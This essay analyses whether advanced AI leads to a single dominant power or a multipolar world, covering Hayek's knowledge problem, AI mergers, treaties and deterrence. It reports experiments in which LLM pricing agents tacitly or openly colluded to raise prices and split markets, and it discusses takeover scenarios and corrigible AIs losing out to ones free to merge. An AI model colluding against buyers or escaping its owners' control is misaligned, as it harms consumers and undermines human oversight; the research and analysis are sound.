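A follower of Hayek can also object that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat knowledge as a fixed stock that AI gradually collects. AI agents create new knowledge as they work. Upadhyaya, in *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier*, describes how an agent in a law firm learns which precedents the partners favour and how much risk a particular client will accept. An agent that handles customer complaints learns which products fail and which words calm people down. None of this knowledge was in the agents' training data. An agent that keeps its notes for a year will know things about its workplace that a more intelligent newcomer does not.

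The formula for N managers shows why this could matter. Suppose AI raises headquarters' capacity from two cafés to ten, which would lower the threshold for λ to 1.24 in a chain of ten. If AI also makes it so easy to start new ventures that there are now 100 of them, headquarters can still process only ten, and the threshold goes back up to about 12. The outcome depends on how K grows relative to N. If local activity becomes complicated as quickly as the central AI becomes capable, the centre never catches up with it.

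A central AI that tried to plan around other companies would also have to predict their AIs, which would be reacting to its plans. Each improvement on one side would make the other side harder to predict. In contrast, Hayek's planner dealt with people whose abilities changed little from year to year.

However, the knowledge would be in the agents, and somebody owns the agents. Hayek's shipper had to carry his knowledge in his head, and he could take it to another employer. An AI agent's notes are files, and its owner can read them, copy them or order the agent to send a summary every hour. If headquarters runs all 100 ventures with its own AI, it can add a copy of that AI for each new venture, and K may then grow as fast as N. The copies would still have different local knowledge, and the centre could never look at all of it at once, but it could still command them, as a general can command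 an army without knowing what every soldier sees.

Knowledge could be widely scattered while authority remained concentrated. For example, a law firm gains bargaining power as its agent learns if the firm owns the agent's notes. If the supplier holds the notes, the firm only becomes more dependent on the supplier.

### Ruling without running everything

In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply Hayek directly to the question of a singleton. They argue that a complete victory for centralisation is much harder than it seems. A central AI would need to know what people want and what they can do, and much of this is missing from the internet. It might have to film and record people wherever they went, and perhaps put probes in their brains. People would resist, as they have resisted earlier attempts by states to watch and plan their lives. Drago and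 Laine planned to build AI tuned to individuals' knowledge, so, like Thinking Machines, they had a project to promote.

Their most important remark, in a footnote, is that one can take over the world without being able to optimise it well, since many governments badly mismanage the territory they rule. In the Soviet Union, for example, planners never solved Hayek's problem and shops were often short of goods, but the Communist Party stayed in power for about seven decades.

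In Martinelli's example, planners succeed only if they provide each of a town's 1,000 people with the exact car that person would have bought in a free market. A singleton only has to notice and defeat threats to its supremacy, which requires knowing about weapons, armies and rival AI projects. Some of that knowledge is local and secret too, but there is far less of it than there is about everybody's taste in cars.

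A singleton could also leave the economy to markets and tax the results. Bostrom's definition allows this, since the top agency could enforce only a few basic conditions. Hayek argued that even a single mind in control of a small economy would have to work with something like prices. He also wrote that local knowledge is useful only if decisions are left to those who have it or made with their active cooperation. A ruler can buy that cooperation with wages or force it with threats. If Hayek was right, we should expect an intelligent singleton to keep markets, but we shouldn't expect markets to prevent one.

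Scattered knowledge is a greater obstacle to a project trying to become a singleton than to an established singleton. While a project is still competing for money, chips and allies, rivals that make better use of their employees' knowledge may overtake it. Running an advanced chip factory, for example, takes a great deal of experience that its engineers could not easily write down, so a project that seized one might be unable to operate it without them. Once no rivals are left, poor use of local knowledge leaves the singleton with less wealth than it could have had, but it doesn't give anyone else the means to take over.

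### What if people are no longer necessary?

Employees' refusal to cooperate matters only as long as somebody needs them. The Hayekian case against an AI singleton usually assumes that people will keep doing most of the work, or at least that the work will keep depending on what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume the opposite. They define transformative AI as systems that can do all the cognitive work that people can do, so on their definition, a lasting human advantage at rare cases or social judgement would mean that such AI had not yet arrived.

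Thinking Machines warns in an essay that if AI did most valuable work with little human input, those in power would have less reason to care about people's needs. Governments and companies now depend on the work of citizens and employees, which gives ordinary people some leverage. The essay treats keeping people involved partly as a technical problem, to be solved with better ways for people and machines to work together. It describes Toyota's decision in 2014 to bring skilled craftsmen back to an automated production line so that their knowledge would keep growing.

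Toyota needed those craftsmen because they could still teach the machines something. A company whose machines learned faster from each other than from people would have little commercial reason to employ such craftsmen. It might keep people for a while to handle unusual cases, but each case could become training data, as the investors' corrections did at Bridgewater. The company might then need fewer people the following year.

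Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge would still apply in an economy where one owner controlled all the robots. Robots in different factories would have different information, and someone would have to decide which factories got scarce materials such as tin. Prices might be the best way to do that. But scattered knowledge restrains a would-be ruler today largely because the people who have it can change jobs, start a rival firm or go on strike. The robots would not demand wages and, if their owner had designed them well, would not try to work for anyone else.

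## Could several competing AIs still end up as one power?

Several independent AIs could still become one power. They might merge, collude or come to follow the same rules, or their owners might put them under a single authority. None of this requires one project to get far ahead, so a market that keeps every lead short would not rule it out. Having only a few large suppliers, as in 2026, could make it easier, because three companies can agree more easily than thirty.

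### Merging for efficiency

Companies tend to stop growing because it is hard to get thousands of people to work towards the same goal. A department may hide bad news, for example, or a manager may care more about promotion than profit. In the post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that these coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, until they cancel out the savings from being large. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If every worker in a company were a copy of one AGI that had the same goals as the chief executive, most of the coordination costs would disappear. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

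A simple formula shows how this could remove the limit on size. Suppose a company with n workers makes a profit of

vn − cn²

where v is what each worker adds and c measures the friction between workers. Profit is highest when n = v/2c. If v is $100,000 and c is $1, the best size is 50,000 workers. If c falls to one cent, the best size is 5 million, and if c falls to zero, there is no limit.

In practice c would not fall to zero. Copies with the same goals have no reason to deceive each other, but they still have to pass on what they learn, and someone has to use it. Dai's argument addresses conflicts of interest but does not solve Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge.

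Merging also lets companies produce more with the same total computing power. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model, and it can also train a better model. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* concludes that its output would more than double if prices stayed the same. If output grows with computing power C as C^(1+g), two equal companies that merged would produce 2^g times their previous combined output, or 7% more for g = 0.1 and 23% more for g = 0.3.

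AIs might also merge without one company buying another. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. If they merge, they avoid some of that, but they have more trouble with managers who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid both problems by creating a third AI that pursued a combination of their goals, such as

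U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each of the original AIs, and w is the weight they agree to give U₁. If the first AI thought it had a 60% chance of winning a fight, it might hold out for a w of about 0.6. Both would gain from the deal because they would avoid the losses from fighting.

One objection is that copies may not stay alike. Even today, two copies of the same model will haggle with each other if one works for a buyer and the other for a seller. If AIs also learned on the job, their weights would diverge, and a copy that had spent five years in a hospital might end up with different goals from one that had spent them in an army. A company could keep its copies alike by replacing them with fresh ones every month, but it would lose much of what they had learned.

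Owners are a greater obstacle, at least for now. In an earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that wasn't corrigible or that answered to different people. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI control their own models, a merger would need both companies' consent, and competition authorities could block it. Dai worried that corrigible AIs would therefore lose out to AIs that were free to merge. If he is right, owners will face commercial pressure to loosen their control.

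Dai also expected some governments to see the advantage of size. A country might nationalise all its productive resources and place them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and then outcompete countries that refused to do the same. This would be extremely risky, because a flaw in that AGI could affect every factory and power station at once. Even if the plan worked and other countries copied it, the world would have several national AIs, each backed by a government and an army. To form a singleton, one of them would still have to defeat the others or reach a deal with them.

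### Collusion between AIs

Separate AIs can act together without merging. Companies, for example, collude openly when they agree to keep prices high, and tacitly when each keeps its prices high because it expects the others to do the same.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would collude tacitly. Two agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could write down plans for the next round. The agents could not communicate except through their prices, and were not told how demand worked or that their competitor was an AI.

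Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that competed normally would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. In the first experiments, which used GPT-4, Fish and colleagues ran 21 pairs of agents with each of two sets of instructions. Agents told that lower prices usually bring more sales charged 1.69 on average. Agents with instructions that emphasized profit charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that emphasized profit. Over 21 runs, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

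The numbers in the experiment explain why high prices can last. If both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 33.75 a round. According to the paper's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to about 1.66 would earn 41.2 in that round. But if its competitor responded by charging the competitive price from then on, each firm would earn only 22.29 a round. The price cut would gain the firm about 7.4 once and cost it about 11.5 in every later round. Collusion therefore pays if the firm values a unit of profit in the next round at more than

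7.4 / (7.4 + 11.5) ≈ 0.39

units of profit now. Almost any company is that patient if each round lasts a day or a week.

The agents behaved as if they saw this. When a competitor cut its price, they tended to cut theirs, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so concern about price wars was at least part of the reason for the high prices. Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference to their prices.

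AI agents can also divide up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents, each running a firm, decide how much of two products to make over 50 rounds. One firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the reverse costs. The price of each product fell as the firms made more of it. In a run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of the product it made more cheaply. Buyers gained 73% as much from the market as they would have under normal competition. By the paper's formulas, they would have gained 67% as much if each firm had behaved as a perfect monopolist.

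Each firm gave up a market and did not return to it. If both firms produced the monopoly quantity of their own product, a firm that also started selling the other's product would have earned about 11% more for one round. Specialising in the cheaper product was also efficient, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because the agents still divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided markets, but only a few cut production enough to hurt buyers.

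Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulated vending business run by Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

Collusion becomes much weaker when the sellers are less alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and varied one factor at a time.

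| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and an older kind of learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

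The way a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw every past price and chose a new one each round kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they competed with each other.

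By Menlo's figures, the American market for AI models in 2026 was about as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal firms, within the range where Keppo's agents colluded most strongly. If thousands of shops, airlines and landlords rent their pricing agents from the same two or three developers, those agents will be more alike than if each company built its own. Buying from several suppliers would help here too.

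But a cartel is still far from a singleton. The agents in these experiments controlled only prices and quantities, and they could stop cooperating at any time. A new competitor or a prosecutor could have ended the arrangement. They also colluded to make money for their firms, so we can infer little about whether AIs would join forces against their owners.

The reasoning that keeps prices high also fails when the stakes are high enough. A firm avoids cutting its price because its competitor can punish it in later rounds, but an AI that could disable all the others in one surprise attack would face no later rounds. AIs that wanted to rule the world together would need a way to prevent such an attack, such as joint control of their weapons, and pricing agents never had to solve that problem. The AIs might find it easier to divide the world and leave each other's territory alone, as Lin's agents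 did with their products. That would be a multipolar outcome unless they also acted together to suppress everyone else.

### Shared values or a common code

A singleton in Bostrom's broad sense can form without any competitor winning, since shared values or a common moral code could be enough. The code would have to be detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's actions.

Suppose AIs that follow a code treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Each AI would gain 10 from this treatment if all the others followed the code, but it loses 3 by obeying the rules. If a fraction x of the others follow the code, an AI that joins gains 10x − 3, which is positive when x is above 30%. Each new follower increases the gain from joining, so once the code passes 30%, it could spread to everyone without force.

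A cheat could pretend to follow the code and avoid the cost, so the code also depends on how well its followers can watch each other. If they catch a cheat with probability d, cheating is worth 10x(1 − d), and being honest is better only if

d > 0.3/x

The others have to catch more than 30% of cheats when all of them follow the code, and more than 60% when only half do. AIs might be better than people at catching cheats, since one AI could in principle inspect another's weights and records. But companies and armies keep their weights secret, and nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from its weights.

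Most shared rules fall far short of creating a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Ships of nearly every country follow the same rules about lights and right of way, but their captains do not form one agency, because the rules don't determine where they sail or what they carry. A code for AIs could be just as limited. In a passage that Dai quotes, Hanson compares people in a world of much more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who mainly need their neighbours to respect their property and are safer if the neighbours use the same law among themselves. A law that covered only property and peace would leave the AIs free to pursue different goals, so Hanson's world would remain multipolar unless some agency became strong enough to enforce the law on everyone. Dai doubts that AIs would need such a law, because AIs that could merge would have nothing left to fight about.

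AIs might come to share values because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. But similar values can still lead to conflict. For example, two AIs that are each completely loyal to their own government have the same kind of value but opposing interests. Even AIs that want the same future may disagree about how to achieve it, and each may think it should be in charge. *AGIs as collectives* points out that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of humans who built on each other's knowledge were. Humans have dominated other apes for thousands of years while fighting one another, without ever being a singleton. Many AIs could likewise be collectively more powerful than people without any one agency controlling them all.

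### Agreements between developers or states

People could also create a single authority on purpose, perhaps to end an arms race. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, and both grew out of world wars. A disaster caused by AI might similarly persuade states to give an international body control over the largest data centres. But states gave up little power to the United Nations, even after tens of millions of deaths. They kept their armies, and five of them kept a veto over the Security Council's decisions.

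In autumn 2026, the leading developers began to coordinate. In September Amodei called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

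Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes what the companies agreed to do. Developers of frontier models should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. A separate internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A board committee should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one.

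On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that the industry limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, raising the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other tests, and said the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

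Rival AI developers might coordinate because shared limits would let a cautious developer slow down without losing its place to a less cautious one. OpenAI, for example, stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety. It says that this hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other labs were following comparable standards.

Neither the September agreement nor the November proposal would create a singleton. Both leave each company in charge of its own models, and a company that broke its word would mainly harm its reputation. Moonshot and the other Chinese developers did not sign the White House agreement. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed rather than a race with only one winner. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για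 την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the two did not settle how to enforce the limits or what part governments would play. It adds that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and that the company's chief scientist accepts that they are hard to compare between labs.

If such limits worked, they would make a runaway lead less likely, because the leader would have to wait at each threshold while others caught up. But limits that bound every country would require someone to inspect data centres worldwide and shut down any that broke the rules. An agency strong enough to enforce the limits against the United States and China could come close to being a singleton itself, particularly if it had its own advanced AI. States could reduce this danger by sharing control of the inspectors, though each could then obstruct inspections at home.

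For now, distrust between states stands in the way of handing their AIs to an international body. Trump said at the signing of an AI safety agreement that the United States could not slow down because it might fall behind China and other countries, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. "Whoever wins SI is going to win," he said, using "SI" for "super intelligence", his new name for AI. A government that believes this will not readily give up its best AI, and it will suspect that any rival who offers to do so is hiding a second one.

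### Why several powers might last

The same distrust could help keep a multipolar world stable. An AI or a country that tries to dominate the others gives them a reason to unite against it. Suppose one power has 40% of the world's military and economic strength and three others have 20% each. The largest could defeat any one of the others, but together they have 60%. If the smaller powers can see what is happening, they should be able to contain the largest without forming a permanent union.

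This balance lasts only if the largest power doesn't grow much faster than the rest. If it grows by 30% a year and the others by 20%, it will be stronger than the other three combined after about five years. The smaller powers would have to act before then, while the danger still looked distant. Each would prefer to leave the fighting to the others, and the largest could offer one of them a good deal to stay out. Real states often fail to unite against the strongest. Many countries are allied with the United States, for example, because they fear a neighbour more.

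Coalitions can help prevent a singleton only if their members already exist and can do some damage. *The polarity problem* starts from the idea that one power is likely to win if later AIs are not established enough to defend themselves, but describes this idea as too vague to settle the question. In late 2026, several labs and several nuclear states could have resisted a would-be ruler, but a runaway lead could quickly change that.

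Hanson's doubts about global coordination also count against most of the ways separate AIs could become one power. To merge, they would have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength. To share a code or a treaty, they would have to check each other's compliance without giving away military secrets. Dai expects AIs to be much better than people at this kind of coordination. He may be right, but nobody has yet shown that two advanced AIs with different owners and secrets to protect can prove their intentions to each other.

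A further argument for stability is that rivals learn from being exploited. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers usually train an AI as if the world would not react to it. When the AI exploits a pattern in how others behave, they change their behaviour and the pattern disappears. They have more reason to change the more heavily the AI exploits it. In the paper's example, AIs that book restaurant tables learn to make false bookings, the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are supposedly full end up with empty tables.

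An AI that tried to dominate its rivals would have the same difficulty, as long as they could react in time. Trivedi and colleagues also note that developers can change an AI within days, while institutions may take months or years to change. A parliament probably could not keep up with the attacker, though a rival AI perhaps could. The argument fails completely against an attack that leaves the victims unable to respond.

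Fear of such an attack could itself break the peace. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that countries might view a world with one dominant AI as a near-existential threat. A country that thought a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might therefore attack first. Suppose it expects to lose L if its rival succeeds, gives this a probability p, and expects an attack to cost it C. If an attack would certainly stop the rival, the country gains by attacking when

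p > C/L

If L is 100 and the country would lose 80 to nuclear retaliation, it should attack only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will succeed. But if it could secretly sabotage the rival's data centre at a loss of 5, a 5% chance of the rival succeeding would be enough. Nuclear deterrence may therefore prevent open war and still leave states with good reason to sabotage each other's AI projects. Successful sabotage might preserve a multipolar world by slowing the leader, but it might also start a war neither side wanted or leave the attacker with no serious rival.

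Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm in a world with several strong powers, and that in some situations trying to prevent one could too. A government decides whether to strike first based on what it believes, so a false report that a rival is about to win could be as dangerous as a true one. Outside audits like those in the White House agreement could correct some false reports, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust an auditor that an American company chose and paid for.
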